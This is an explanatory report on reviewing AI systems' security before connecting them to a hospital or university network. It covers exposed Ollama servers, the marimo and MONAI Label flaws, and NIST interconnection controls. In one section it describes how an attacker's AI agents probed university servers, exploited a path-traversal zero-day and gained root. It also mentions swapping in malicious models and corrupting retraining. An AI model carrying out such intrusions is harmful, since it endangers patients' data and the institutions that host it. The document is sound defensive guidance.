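# Security assessment of AI systems before they join an institution's network

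## What is being reviewed, and what changes when it is connected?

In a pre-connection security assessment, an institution such as a university, hospital, company or government agency reviews an AI system before letting it exchange data with the rest of the network. The reviewers list what the system contains and work out how someone could attack it and what an attacker could reach through it. A named official then uses their findings to decide whether the system may go live.

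The review covers the whole AI system, which is the model together with the software, data, accounts and machines that train, store and run it. The model itself is a file of numbers, adjusted by training until they turn inputs into useful outputs. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, treats the deployed model as one software component among sensors, storage and other machinery. It sorts the places where an attacker can do damage into models, data, software, the run-time environment and hardware. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (NCSC-NZ, 2026), guidance that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre issued with agencies from seven other countries, covers much the same areas and adds the outside services that a system depends on.

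### The parts, and what passes between them

A dataset enters through a data pipeline, the chain of jobs that collects, cleans and delivers data for training or use. With medical images, one job might copy scans from an archive, another remove patients' names, and a third write the result to a dataset store. NCSC-NZ observes that organisations often keep training data in one place so that training can fetch it quickly. That data may well be sensitive, and a thief who gets into the store can reach all of it.

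Researchers explore the data on a notebook server, a program such as Jupyter that lets a user run code on a remote machine from a web browser. After choosing a method, they start a training job, a long computation that reads the dataset and writes a model file. That file goes into a model registry, a store such as MLflow that keeps versions of trained models and their records. For hospitals, *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025) recommends a registry that records each model's version, training data, algorithm, settings and owner. Serving software such as vLLM, Triton or Ollama then loads a chosen version and answers requests to it over a network.

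A request takes a shorter path. A program on someone's workstation sends an input to the serving software, which may or may not check who sent it. Preprocessing code converts the input to the form the model expects, the model computes an output, and the serving software sends it back. The preprocessing step is easy to overlook, but Smith and Ingram point out that an attacker who alters how this step rescales numbers can skew the results without touching the model. In many systems the two paths also connect, because users' corrections are added to the dataset for the next round of training.

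Every handover needs permission. The training job needs a key to the dataset store, the serving machine needs a key to the registry, and the pipeline needs an account on whatever system the data comes from. The passwords, keys and tokens that grant this access are often stored in files or settings on the machines that use them, so reviewers count them as separate parts of the system.

An intruder with access to the registry, the serving machinery or the retraining pipeline may not need clever mathematics to attack a model. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey about devices that link brains to computers, describes how such an intruder could, for instance, swap in a malicious version of the model or corrupt the retraining so that safety-critical behaviour gradually gets worse. The survey treats these routes as identical to the ones into ordinary cloud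 software.

### What interconnection changes

While such a system runs alone in a laboratory on copied data, a break-in mostly hurts the people who run it. An interconnection is a lasting link that lets two systems or networks exchange data, so a break-in can then harm others too. *Managing the Security of Information Exchanges* (Dempsey, Pillitteri and Regenscheid, 2021), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, defines a system interconnection as a direct connection between systems in different "authorization boundaries". An authorisation boundary encloses everything that one official has approved to run as a unit. A hospital's laboratory server and its central records system can therefore count as two systems if different people manage them. Reading a public website in a browser does not create an interconnection. The link may join whole networks or only two applications, as when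 one system relies on another to check its users' logins.

After connection, more people and machines can reach the AI system, and it can reach more of them. Often the larger change is in whose property is at risk. Patients who never took part in a study, and employees who have never heard of it, may now have records or passwords reachable from a research server. Dempsey and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises one system can use the link as a "conduit" to the other, and that each side usually has little or no control over how the other runs its machines.

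How much it inherits depends on what the link permits. Dempsey and colleagues distinguish transferring information from giving access to it where it is stored. A transfer creates another copy that someone must protect. Giving access avoids the copy, and the owner can limit that access to a single application or to reading only. AI project teams tend to want a copy because training reads the same data many times.

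A machine's exposure can also change without anyone installing anything. For example, Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer, listens by default only at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to reach itself, so only programs on the same machine can send it requests. It requires no login on this local interface. These defaults suit a laptop with one user better than a shared research machine, where anyone with an account can send requests to Ollama without logging in to it.

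A single setting makes the program accept connections from the network rather than only from its own machine. Because it has no login, on a campus network it is then open to every student laptop, every visitor's device and every office computer that an attacker already controls, even when a firewall keeps the internet out. If the machine is open to the internet, anyone can use the program. *Ollama API Accessed from External Network*, a detection rule from the security software company Elastic, raises an alert when an Ollama server accepts a connection from an external address, because strangers could then steal models or feed them their own instructions. The program is the same in each case, so reviewers have to check the setting on the actual machine and the firewall in front of it rather than rely on the product's defaults.

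### The basic terms, in one case

A vulnerability is a flaw or unsafe setting that an attacker could use. The open-source notebook server marimo had one until its makers fixed it in version 0.23.0 in spring 2026. The server checked logins on its other connections but not on the one that opened a command terminal. Anyone who could reach the server could therefore run their own code on it over the network, which is called remote code execution.

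NIST's *CVE-2026-39987 Detail* is the official US record of this flaw, and it shows how defenders keep track of such things:

- The CVE, here CVE-2026-39987, is a public identifier for one known software vulnerability, so that everyone can be sure they mean the same flaw.
- CVSS is a score from 0 to 10 for how severe a vulnerability is. GitHub, the software-hosting company, gave this one 9.3, which counts as critical.
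- The KEV catalogue is the list that the US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps of vulnerabilities that attackers have actually exploited. CISA added the marimo flaw on 23 April 2026, with 7 May as the deadline for action.

A threat is someone or something that could do harm, together with the way it could do so. One example is a criminal who searches the internet for open notebook servers to steal the keys stored on them. According to Dempsey and colleagues, assessing risk means determining threats, vulnerabilities, likelihoods and impacts. An unpatched marimo server carries little risk on a laptop if it accepts only local connections and holds no keys, but the same version carries a great deal if it is open to the internet with cloud passwords on its disk.

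A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before the software's makers know of it or have a fix. The marimo flaw falls just outside this definition. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Marimo Flaw Exploited Hours After Public Disclosure*, marimo's makers announced the flaw on 8 April, and the first attack came roughly nine hours later, from someone who had worked out the method from the announcement. It would have been a zero-day if the attacker had found the flaw independently and used it in March, before the makers knew. The difference would have mattered very little to an institution that installs updates once a week.

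Lateral movement is when an attacker moves from one compromised machine to others on the network. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026), a report from the security company Sysdig, describes an intrusion on 10 May in which the attacker compromised a marimo server reachable from the internet, used stolen credentials to get into an internal database, and copied its contents. Clark says the whole chain took under an hour, but the report's timestamps span about 69 minutes. The last stage took less than two minutes.

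That intrusion also shows a limit of the severity score. GitHub rated the marimo flaw as having a high impact on the server itself and none on any other system, because the rating covers the flaw and not the setting in which the software is installed. The database was lost because of the credentials stored on the server and the access they gave. No score assigned to a product can account for that. (CVSS also does not estimate how likely an attack is; defenders use a different measure, EPSS, for that.) Only someone who knows the particular network can work out what a break-in would lead to, which is much of the reason for reviewing each system before it joins.

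### Neither a model test nor an ordinary IT review

Most tests of AI measure how often the model's answers are right and whether it refuses what it should refuse. A security review before connection examines the system that produces and handles those answers. Smith and Ingram cite a scheme for testing AI systems that treats robustness against deceptive inputs, a cyber assessment of the AI component, and performance under the conditions of actual use as separate pillars.

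Good results in one assessment are weak evidence about the others. A secure system can give bad medical advice, and a model that outlines tumours accurately might still come in a file that installs malware. NCSC-NZ warns that hidden code in a model can run while the model performs as expected, so an accuracy test would not reveal it.

The subjects overlap when an attacker wants to change the model's answers. Smith and Ingram argue that, for an attacker who already has access to the system, breaking into the software around the model is often more practical than computing a deceptive input. The institution largely determines who gets that access when it decides which systems to connect. Reviewers therefore spend more time on who can replace the model file than on how the model responds to a doctored scan.

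The difference from an ordinary IT review is smaller. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies of four allied countries, notes that organisations typically deploy AI systems in existing IT infrastructure and says the usual security requirements apply there too. Patching, firewalls and strong logins matter just as much, but several assumptions that work for office software fail for AI systems.

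Some common formats for model files can carry hidden program code, which runs as soon as someone loads the file. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on the public sharing site Hugging Face in early 2024, and others were finding more a year later. The NSA therefore recommends inspecting a newly obtained model in a separate, secured zone before running it in the institution's working environment.

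A notebook server is meant to run whatever code its users type, so reviewers can't assume that a stranger's code running there means something has gone wrong. "The whole point of Jupyter is arbitrary code execution," according to Jupyter's security documentation. Reviewers usually ask whether an outsider could make a machine run code. Here the answer is obvious, so they need to ask who can log in and what the machine can reach once they have.

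Research tools also vary in whether they come with a login, which an IT department may take for granted in server software. Ollama's local interface has none, Jupyter generates an access token by default but lets the operator switch it off, and marimo had a login that one connection bypassed. A reviewer who asks only whether the product supports logins would be told that Jupyter and marimo do, and could still miss an open server.

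### An example: the imaging system of a university hospital

A hypothetical research group at a university hospital has built an AI system to outline lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, on CT scans. Its design is ordinary. The open-source project MONAI offers a labelling server that suggests which scan a specialist should mark up next and improves its predictions from the specialist's corrections. MONAI can work on scans stored on a local disk or in a PACS, the archive hospitals use for medical images. XNAT (2025) describes a demonstration in which a hospital sends scans to XNAT, an image store for researchers, which automatically passes them to MONAI's server, and the results return to the hospital's archive. A summary can also go by email to the head of the project.

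The invented system has six parts:

| Part | What it does | Who or what uses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scan-labelling server | Shows scans in a browser and saves the outlines that specialists draw | Radiologists |
| Notebook server | Runs the researchers' code for exploring data and trying out methods | Data scientists and doctoral students |
| Dataset store | Holds the scans and their outlines | The labelling server, the notebook server and the training job |
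| Training job | Produces a new model file from the stored data every week | Starts on a schedule |
| Model registry | Keeps each version of the model, with a record of its origin | The training job and the serving machine |
| Serving machine | Loads the current model and returns an outline for each new scan | Radiologists' workstations |

The group downloaded a general-purpose imaging model from a public site and has been training it further on scans from the hospital. So far everything has run on a separate laboratory network. A doctoral student brings over new scans on an encrypted drive, with the patients' names removed. Each server has its own short list of local accounts.

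The group now wants to use the system on current patients, and it asks the hospital to connect all six parts to two central systems, the image archive and the staff login directory. The archive holds the scans of every patient the hospital has treated in the past fifteen years, and the directory checks every employee's password. New scans would then arrive automatically, staff would sign in with their usual hospital accounts, and the serving machine would write its outlines to the archive, where doctors would see them next to the original images.

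## How often are AI servers connected without protection, and what has followed?

Nobody knows what share of AI servers go online without protection, because the best evidence comes from internet scans, which can count open servers but not those behind a firewall. A scan tries many public addresses and records which ones answer. Several research groups have scanned for Ollama, which is easy to recognise and has no built-in login.

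### What the scans counted

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that a 293-day scan, mostly in 2025, found 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries. A host here is a machine that answered from the public internet, and the scan recorded these machines 7.23 million times in all. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, gathered the data with Censys, a company that maps machines on the internet.

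Those sightings were spread very unevenly across hosts. About 13% of the hosts appeared more than 100 times each and produced nearly 76% of all observations, while another 36% (roughly 63,000) appeared only once. A server exposed for an afternoon by a wrong setting therefore adds as much to the total number of hosts as one a company left open all year. SentinelLABS estimates the persistent core at about 23,000 hosts, which is a better measure of lasting exposure. About 5,000 hosts were both capable and reliably online, with an average uptime of 87%.

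Over 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, a language model's ability to ask other software to do something, such as run code or search a file store. SentinelLABS considers tool calling on an open server without a login the most severe risk it found. However, the percentage comes from the list of abilities that each server returns when asked. A model that supports tool calls only writes out a request, which another program has to carry out, and the list doesn't show whether such a program exists. The share of servers that could act on a stranger's instructions is probably lower.

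An open server can do harm even if its model has no access to tools. In the simplest misuse, a stranger has the model write spam while the owner pays for the electricity. SentinelLABS also saw combinations of models typical of systems that look up an organisation's documents before answering. An outsider may be able to ask such a system for passwords or project plans mentioned in the documents, without breaking into a file store. SentinelLABS infers this risk from the configurations and does not report an actual case.

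Other researchers reached very different totals. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, a newsletter article, compares two searches on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The security research group Cisco Talos ran the first, and the newsletter's writer repeated it seven months later. NewMaxx (2026), in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*, reports an estimate from the security company Cyera. Another security company, Rapid7, counted open servers on one day in November 2026.

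| Who counted | When | What the figure covers | Ollama servers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days, mostly in 2025 | Every host that answered at least once | 175,108 |
| Cisco Talos | September 2025 | Results of one Shodan query | 1,139 |
| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | April 2026 | Results of the same query | Over 25,000 |
| Cyera | May 2026 | Estimate of servers exposed to the internet | Roughly 300,000 |
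| Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | Open servers on that day | 7,675 |

### Why the totals differ so much

Much of the gap arises because the published total adds up hosts found over months. The 7.23 million sightings average about 24,700 a day. If the scanners recorded each host no more than once a day, this is also the number of hosts they found on an average day. It is a seventh of the published total and very close to the number Shodan returned in April 2026.

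Changing addresses can further inflate a count taken over a long period. Many home internet providers give customers a new address from time to time, so a scanner that identifies machines by address may count one computer several times. In one SentinelLABS classification, 56% of the hosts were on the networks of telephone and internet providers, which include home connections.

Researchers can also mean different things by "open": that a machine identifies itself as Ollama, that it shows its list of models to anyone, or that it answers anyone's questions. A server behind a separate login page could meet the first definition but not the last. A strict definition may partly explain why Rapid7's figure is so low.

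Some apparent servers are decoys that security companies set up to watch attackers, and scans that don't identify them count them as real servers left unprotected. According to ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026), GreyNoise's decoys recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026.

Growth is also hard to measure because the search tools change. The Shodan results rose 22-fold in seven months. The newsletter's writer grants that Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama but doubts that this explains the whole rise. The SentinelLABS scan suggests that better recognition could explain most of it. That scan found a persistent core of about 23,000 hosts in a period that included September 2025, when the first Shodan query returned only 1,139, so the query probably missed most of the servers that were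 already online.

### What strangers do with open servers, and what scans miss

Rapid7 saw signs of activity by strangers on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers it examined, or 54.8%. GreyNoise's analysts judged that most sessions on their decoys were reconnaissance, in which attackers look for weaknesses and work out what organisations run. Neither finding measures how many break-ins occurred or how much anyone lost.

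An open server is more dangerous when its software has a flaw. On 5 May 2026, Cyera disclosed a flaw in the part of Ollama that loads model files. NewMaxx explains that anyone who could reach an affected server could read parts of its memory, which might hold keys or other users' conversations. Ollama had released a fix on 25 February, but an owner who does not know that a server is open has little reason to update it quickly.

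All these counts miss servers that can be reached only from inside an institution's network, which is their greatest limitation for that institution. A campus server of this kind is not counted even if 20,000 students can use it without logging in. The scans also give little information about who owns the machines. SentinelLABS could not classify 16% to 19% of the hosts it found, depending on the method. Its categories include academic networks, so some of the servers were at universities. But a hospital or university can learn almost nothing about its own exposure from a worldwide total, so it has to scan its own network from the inside.

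### The attack on MONAI Label

In September 2026 attackers took over a medical-imaging server at a university in East Asia. It ran MONAI Label, the MONAI project's labelling server, which is the kind the hospital group in the earlier example uses. Amazon's threat intelligence team published its findings on 20 November, and *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) quotes them at length.

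Amazon learned of the campaign because the attacker had made a similar mistake. On 10 September its investigators came across a server running Cairn, an open-source program that directs several AI agents towards a goal. The server was on the internet with no login. A great deal is known about this campaign because the server held the operator's prompts and the agents' full history. A more careful attacker would have left no such record, so nobody can say how many similar campaigns there have been.

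The operator had given the agents a list of university addresses and one goal, to "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to type commands on a machine. The agents chose their own methods and worked for about 48 hours, starting on 8 September. Amazon links the operator to China with moderate confidence, based on the language of the prompts, the clock settings and the choice of targets. According to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026), Amazon has not identified the group responsible or shown that any state was involved.

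Most of the campaign failed, according to *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026). At one university, the agents spent about 16 hours and 148 steps on a Redis database, which programs use to store data they need quickly, without success. Bot Mutiny's *Amazon* (2026) describes that database as open, so even an unprotected service does not always give an attacker control of the machine. The agents also tried more than 30,000 username and password combinations on another university's GPU server, a machine with the graphics processors that AI work needs, but none worked.

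The agents succeeded against MONAI Label because of a flaw that nobody had reported. When someone uploaded a file, the program used a name supplied by the sender to decide where to store it, and did not check that the file stayed inside the storage folder. This flaw, called path traversal, let a stranger write files wherever the program's account had permission to write, and in some of those places a file can lead to remote code execution. The agents took about 11 minutes to go from working out what requests the server accepts to writing files on it.

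Some headlines described this as a complete takeover in 11 minutes, but Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 013*, points out that the agents gained control of the machine in a later session. They then had root access, which allowed them to do anything on the machine. The Hacker News notes that the result on another MONAI Label server would depend on how its owner runs it and what its account can do.

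The agents needed no password. MONAI Label has supported logins since version 0.7.0, according to MONAI's *What's New*, but they are off by default. Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026) adds that the project's instructions warn against putting the server on the internet.

Accounts of what happened next differ. Greig writes that the attacker used the same flaw to breach a second university. The Hacker News reports that the operator gave the agents a tunnel into a second university network that ran the same software, but that Amazon believes, and has not confirmed, that the attacker got in through the same flaw. Its follow-up article, *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026), adds that the operator then directed the agents at other machines there. The operator was attempting lateral movement, which a firewall between the university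 and the internet does little to stop once the attacker has a tunnel.

### When a fix became available

Reports conflict on whether a fixed version exists because the answer changed within days. The maintainers corrected the source code on 19 October and published a security notice on 18 November. When The Hacker News wrote about the flaw on 21 November, the newest installable version was still 0.8.5, from 2024. Suriq reports that version 0.8.6 was released with the fix on 22 November, and that version 0.8.8, released on 25 November, closed two more critical holes that remained in 0.8.6.

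Users therefore waited 34 days after the fix appeared in the source code before they could install it in the usual way. The fix was public during that time, so anyone who followed the project's code could have worked out its purpose. The first fixed version came more than ten weeks after the campaign began.

CISA added the flaw, CVE-2026-133968 (CVSS score 9.8), to the KEV catalogue on 23 November and gave US federal agencies until 26 November to act. Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026) notes that the deadline binds only federal civilian agencies, though others can use it as a guide to urgency. Suriq warns that upgrading fixes the flaw but does not reveal whether someone has already exploited it, so anyone who had left a server reachable also needed to look for signs of a break-in.

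### Which parts of a review would have caught it

If the first university had scanned its server for known flaws in August 2026, before connecting it, the scan would have found nothing to report about this one. Such a scan compares the versions of installed software with lists of published vulnerabilities, and the CVE did not appear until November. Amazon is highly confident that the flaw was a zero-day because its investigators could find no earlier fix, notice or database entry. In late 2024 Snyk's *monailabel*, an entry in a database that developers use to check software packages, listed "No known security issues" for version 0.8.4. Prompt updating would not have helped either, because a server with every release installed was as exposed as one several versions behind.

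An asset inventory would have helped, but only as a first step. Suriq observes that research groups often start MONAI Label with a single command on a workstation or rented cloud machine, outside the central IT department's update routine. A reviewer who followed the scans from the archive to the specialists' screens would have found the program and could have recorded its owner. The university could also have used that entry in November to identify which machine to take offline.

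The most direct check is to send the server a harmless request from another machine without logging in. With its default settings, MONAI Label would have answered, and the reviewer would have found a serious problem without knowing anything about path traversal. Switching on the login would have shut out agents that had no account. The failed attack on the GPU server is some evidence that this works, since more than 30,000 password guesses failed there. But Suriq reports that an ordinary annotator's account was enough to use the flaw, so anyone who stole one specialist's password could still have got in.

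Anyone reviewing the server's network placement would have asked why strangers could reach it. If the firewall had admitted only the specialists' workstations, the agents could not have reached the server directly from the internet, though they could still have reached it by first compromising one of those workstations. Reviewers could also have asked why the program could run as root. If it had run under a restricted account, the attacker might still have run code and read the scans that the server needed for its work, but would have had a harder time taking over the rest of the machine.

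Monitoring would have been a poor substitute for these checks. CJ Moses, the Amazon security chief who presented the findings, said an agent this fast can finish before many security teams have looked at the first alert.

It is harder to say whether a deeper test would have uncovered the flaw itself. A skilled tester might well have found it, since path traversal is an old and familiar kind of mistake and the agents found this instance in minutes with no inside knowledge. The tester could perhaps have used the same software, because Cairn is open source and Bot Mutiny says its makers built it for defenders. But a test that finds no flaw is weaker evidence than one that does. The agents spent 16 hours on the Redis database without finding a way in, but there may still have been one.

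Each of the hospital group's servers has a short list of local accounts. The reviewer has to find out whether these accounts protect the labelling program or only the machine it runs on, a distinction that is easy to miss. If the program is open, a few researchers on the laboratory network can already use it without a password. After connection, any computer in the hospital that can reach the server could do the same, and the server would have a link to the archive with fifteen years of patients' scans.

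## Who requires a review, and what steps do they set out?

No single law makes every institution review an AI system before connecting it to its network. US federal agencies have the most detailed duties and work from NIST's published procedures. Hospitals, universities and companies often have to protect certain kinds of data, but they have more freedom in how they carry out a review. They can also use NIST's procedures for free.

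### Connecting two systems, from planning to disconnection

The first edition of NIST's guide to interconnections, Special Publication 800-47 (2002), dealt with direct links between systems that different organisations own and run. The 2021 revision, by Dempsey and colleagues, extends the guide to any exchange of information across an authorisation boundary, including email attachments, shared databases and portable drives. It also offers a wider choice of agreements and matches them to the harm that losing the information would cause.

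This change affects the hospital group in the earlier example. If different officials are responsible for the laboratory and the image archive, the doctoral student who carries scans between them on an encrypted drive is already making an exchange. The hospital should have a record of it, and perhaps an agreement, before anyone asks for a permanent link.

The procedure has four phases. In the planning phase, a team from both sides writes down why they need the exchange, what it will cost and what could go wrong. The team then works out how to protect the information, drafts the agreements and submits them to the official responsible for each system. Either official can reject the exchange, or set further requirements and a timetable for meeting them.

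Some of the planning team's questions are especially relevant to AI projects. The team asks how little data the project needs. The hospital group has asked for a link to an archive with fifteen years of scans, but outlining nodules for current patients requires only their chest scans. The team also asks what else each system connects to. The archive's managers need to know about every link the notebook server has, because an intruder could reach the archive through any of them. The team also settles who owns the information after the exchange, whether the receiver may reuse it and how the receiver will destroy it.

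In the second phase, the two sides establish the link. Dempsey and colleagues want the security measures in place first, since a link without them could expose both systems to outsiders. Staff then test the link under realistic conditions, if possible away from the working systems, and test again after fixing any problems. Before switching the link on, each side reassesses and reauthorises its own system, so the archive's system needs a new review as well as the AI.

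Maintaining the link means managing accounts, reading logs, repeating the security assessment at agreed intervals and warning the other side about incidents and planned changes. Both sides also periodically review whether they still need the link. Because the hospital group produces a new model every week, it would have to agree with the archive's managers on which changes need joint approval. A meeting about every model version would be impractical, but a new serving program or outside connection probably needs one.

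The last phase is discontinuing the exchange. Normally the side that wants to stop gives written notice and waits for a reply. In an emergency, the system's owner can cut the link at once and telephone the other side. If the owner is unavailable, a deputy can decide, using criteria the institution wrote in advance. In the marimo intrusion, the attacker copied the database in less than two minutes, so a hospital that must first find someone authorized to disconnect will probably be too late.

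### The agreements

The amount of paperwork depends mainly on the method of exchange and the impact level. The impact level is low, moderate or high, based on the harm that would result if the information leaked, changed or became unavailable. Officials rate these three kinds of loss separately, so a hospital might rate a false outline in a patient's record as more harmful than an hour without the service.

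For low-impact information sent by email, Dempsey and colleagues suggest only a log entry. For a system interconnection, they suggest an interconnection security agreement and a memorandum of understanding at every impact level. The memorandum covers aims, responsibilities and costs. At the moderate and high levels, they add user agreements, non-disclosure agreements and a service-level agreement on how reliable the link must be. They offer these as a starting point and leave the final choice to the institution.

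The interconnection security agreement contains the technical terms. Dempsey and colleagues provide a template, which the hospital might fill in like this:

| What the agreement records | What the hospital might enter |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose and direction | New chest scans go from the archive to the serving machine, and outlines come back |
| Services | Transfer of scans and outlines only |
| Information and its impact level | Identifiable scans and outlines, with a rating for each |
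| Users | Radiologists with a hospital account |
| Security requirements | Encryption, and a login at both ends |
| Incident reporting | Whom each side calls, and how soon |
| Event logs | Which requests each side records, and how long it keeps the records |
| Drawing of the connection | Every machine on the path |
| Validity | One year, with a notice period for ending it earlier |

Reviewers can learn a lot from the drawing if it is complete. A drawing of only the archive and the serving machine would leave out the notebook server, which shares a dataset store with the rest of the AI system. An intruder on the notebook server might be able to reach the archive through that store.

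### Five controls and the order of work

Interconnection is one part of NIST's wider guidance. SP 800-53 catalogues security and privacy measures, called controls, and the Risk Management Framework sets out the steps an agency follows to apply them. The agency first prepares, which includes identifying what it has to protect. It then categorises the system by impact level, selects controls, implements them and assesses whether they work. A senior official decides whether to authorise the system, and staff monitor it for as long as it runs.

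Reviewers of a new connection meet five of the controls most often:

| Control | What the institution has to do | When most of the work happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CA-3, information exchange | Approve each link to another system and record its terms in an agreement | Before authorisation, with regular reviews afterwards |
| CA-9, internal system connections | Authorise and document links between parts of the same system | During implementation, with regular reviews afterwards |
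| CM-8, system component inventory | Keep an accurate list of the system's components | From preparation onwards |
| RA-3, risk assessment | Identify threats and vulnerabilities, and judge the likelihood and size of the harm | During preparation, and again after major changes |
| RA-5, vulnerability monitoring and scanning | Look for known weaknesses, analyse the results and fix them | During assessment and monitoring |

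Formally, an agency selects all five in the framework's third step. They belong to NIST's baseline, or standard selection, even for low-impact systems.

Whether CA-3 or CA-9 applies depends on where the hospital draws the authorisation boundary. If the AI system has its own boundary, its link to the archive connects two systems, and CA-3 requires an agreement. If one boundary surrounds both, the link is internal and falls under CA-9, which requires less paperwork. An intruder on the notebook server could reach the same scans either way, so reviewers should be wary if the hospital widens the boundary shortly before making a connection.

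### What the general rules leave open for AI

NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, a page about its plans for AI, describes the existing controls as a common foundation for managing risk to AI systems, using much the same methods as for other software. The attack on MONAI Label supports this view, since ordinary protections would have made the attack much harder. But the general rules give little guidance on several components of an AI system.

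Both CM-8 and RA-5 can miss model files. CM-8 requires a list of components but lets the institution decide how detailed to make it. A list that covers only machines and installed programs may satisfy an auditor and still omit a model that a student downloaded last month. In practice, an ordinary scanner used for RA-5 also misses a model file with hidden code in it, because the file has no CVE for the scanner to find.

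Under SP 800-47, the two sides decide what happens to the shared data when an exchange ends, which may include erasing it. Dempsey and colleagues give no advice on models trained on that data. Models can sometimes reproduce parts of their training data, so deleting the scans might not remove all the patient information. The hospital can address this in its own agreement, but the template doesn't cover it.

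A reviewer can apply the usual controls on logins, accounts and network access to notebook servers, but none of the five controls above deals specifically with such programs.

### The guidance that is finished

The best starting point is still *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the NSA and its partners published in April 2024. It is meant for institutions that run externally developed AI systems on their own machines or in a private cloud, not for those that only use a service another organisation runs. The hospital group falls partly outside its scope because it trains its downloaded model further. For design and development, the NSA refers readers to a companion guide, *Guidelines for secure AI system development*.

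The NSA's advice fills several of the gaps. It recommends making a hash of every model release and keeping the hashes in a secure vault. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The NSA also recommends scanning models for malicious code with specialised tools, where these exist, and keeping models and code in a version control system that tracks changes. For training data, it recommends keeping a catalogue of trusted sources and checking the list of data sources for any model trained by others, if one is available.

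The NSA's advice on organisation may be just as useful to a university. The person accountable for the institution's cybersecurity should also be accountable for the AI system's. If a group outside the IT department runs the system, it should work with that department to confirm that the environment the system runs in meets the institution's standards. The NSA also tells institutions to require the system's main developer to provide a threat model, an account of how someone could attack the system. This is a sensible demand to make of a supplier, but it is harder to enforce when the developer is a volunteer project or has moved to another university.

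The guide has no separate advice on notebook servers. Its general recommendations, such as firewalls that admit only listed connections, still apply to them.

Government agencies added to this guidance in 2026, when the NSA, Australia's cybersecurity agency, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and others released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (NSA, 2026; CISA, 2026). The guide covers agents, which are AI systems that can act with limited human supervision. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) lists repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks as ones that agents can automate. The hospital's imaging model is not an agent, but the guide would become relevant if the group let a language model fetch records or run code.

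In October, the NSA (2026) joined NIST, CISA and others in advising organisations on how to prepare for and manage incidents involving AI. Before a system is connected, reviewers can use this advice to check whether the project has an incident plan.

### The drafts, and their new names

NIST is also drafting two sets of AI guidance directly relevant to such reviews. Both changed names in 2026. An executive order of 29 September required US agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Existing publications keep their old wording, so a reviewer has to search for both the old and new terms.

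The first set consists of overlays for the SP 800-53 catalogue of controls. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one type of system by selecting controls, adding explanations and suggesting values where the catalogue leaves a blank. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems until it took this name on 20 October 2026. NIST plans overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers.

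Progress has been slow. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it had only an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, the type that the imaging model most resembles. In that outline, NIST (2026) set a new target of publishing the draft between April and June 2026. On 20 October, the January outline was still the newest version on the project's page. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

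NIST's outline applies the rule that users should have only the access they need to services, models and data pipelines as well. It proposes controls on the origin of components, the integrity of software and the prevention of data theft, which reviewers could apply to model files and datasets. RA-5, on vulnerability scanning, is the only one of the eleven controls in the sample table for which NIST marks a blank to fill in, so an institution may eventually get advice on settings such as how often to scan.

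The list of proposed additions includes CA-3 but not CM-8 or CA-9. NIST calls the list incomplete and assumes that the institution already has the baseline for moderate-impact systems, which includes both missing controls. That assumption is reasonable for a federal agency. But a university laboratory that starts from the overlay could easily overlook the inventory (CM-8) and internal connections (CA-9), controls it is especially likely to lack.

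The second draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is broader and applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI in defence and defending against attackers who use AI. Only the first directly concerns a review before connection. The profile helps an institution set priorities, while the overlays are meant to help it put particular controls into practice.

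Megas and colleagues published this preliminary draft in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. The project's page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, gives its status as "Reviewing Comments" and lists three working sessions in April and May 2026. According to NIST's report on a January workshop, participants raised the lack of consistent terms for AI and asked how stable the profile would be over time. An initial public draft has to come before any final version.

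On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft revision of its classification of attacks on AI and defences against them, with a focus on agents, and invited comments until 18 December. Its terms should help reviewers describe threats consistently, but it doesn't set out a procedure for approving a connection. The outline for the overlays links its controls to attacks in the 2025 edition, so NIST may have to update those links.

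An institution can take useful questions from all these drafts, but a supplier's promise of "compliance" with them gives very little assurance because NIST could still change any item.

### Europe's rules

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. It lists tampering with training data or models, deceptive inputs and attacks on confidentiality, threats that general IT rules leave implicit. The duty falls mainly on the provider, who develops the system or has it developed and then supplies it or puts it into use under their own name. A hospital that builds a system for its own patients may therefore be a provider.

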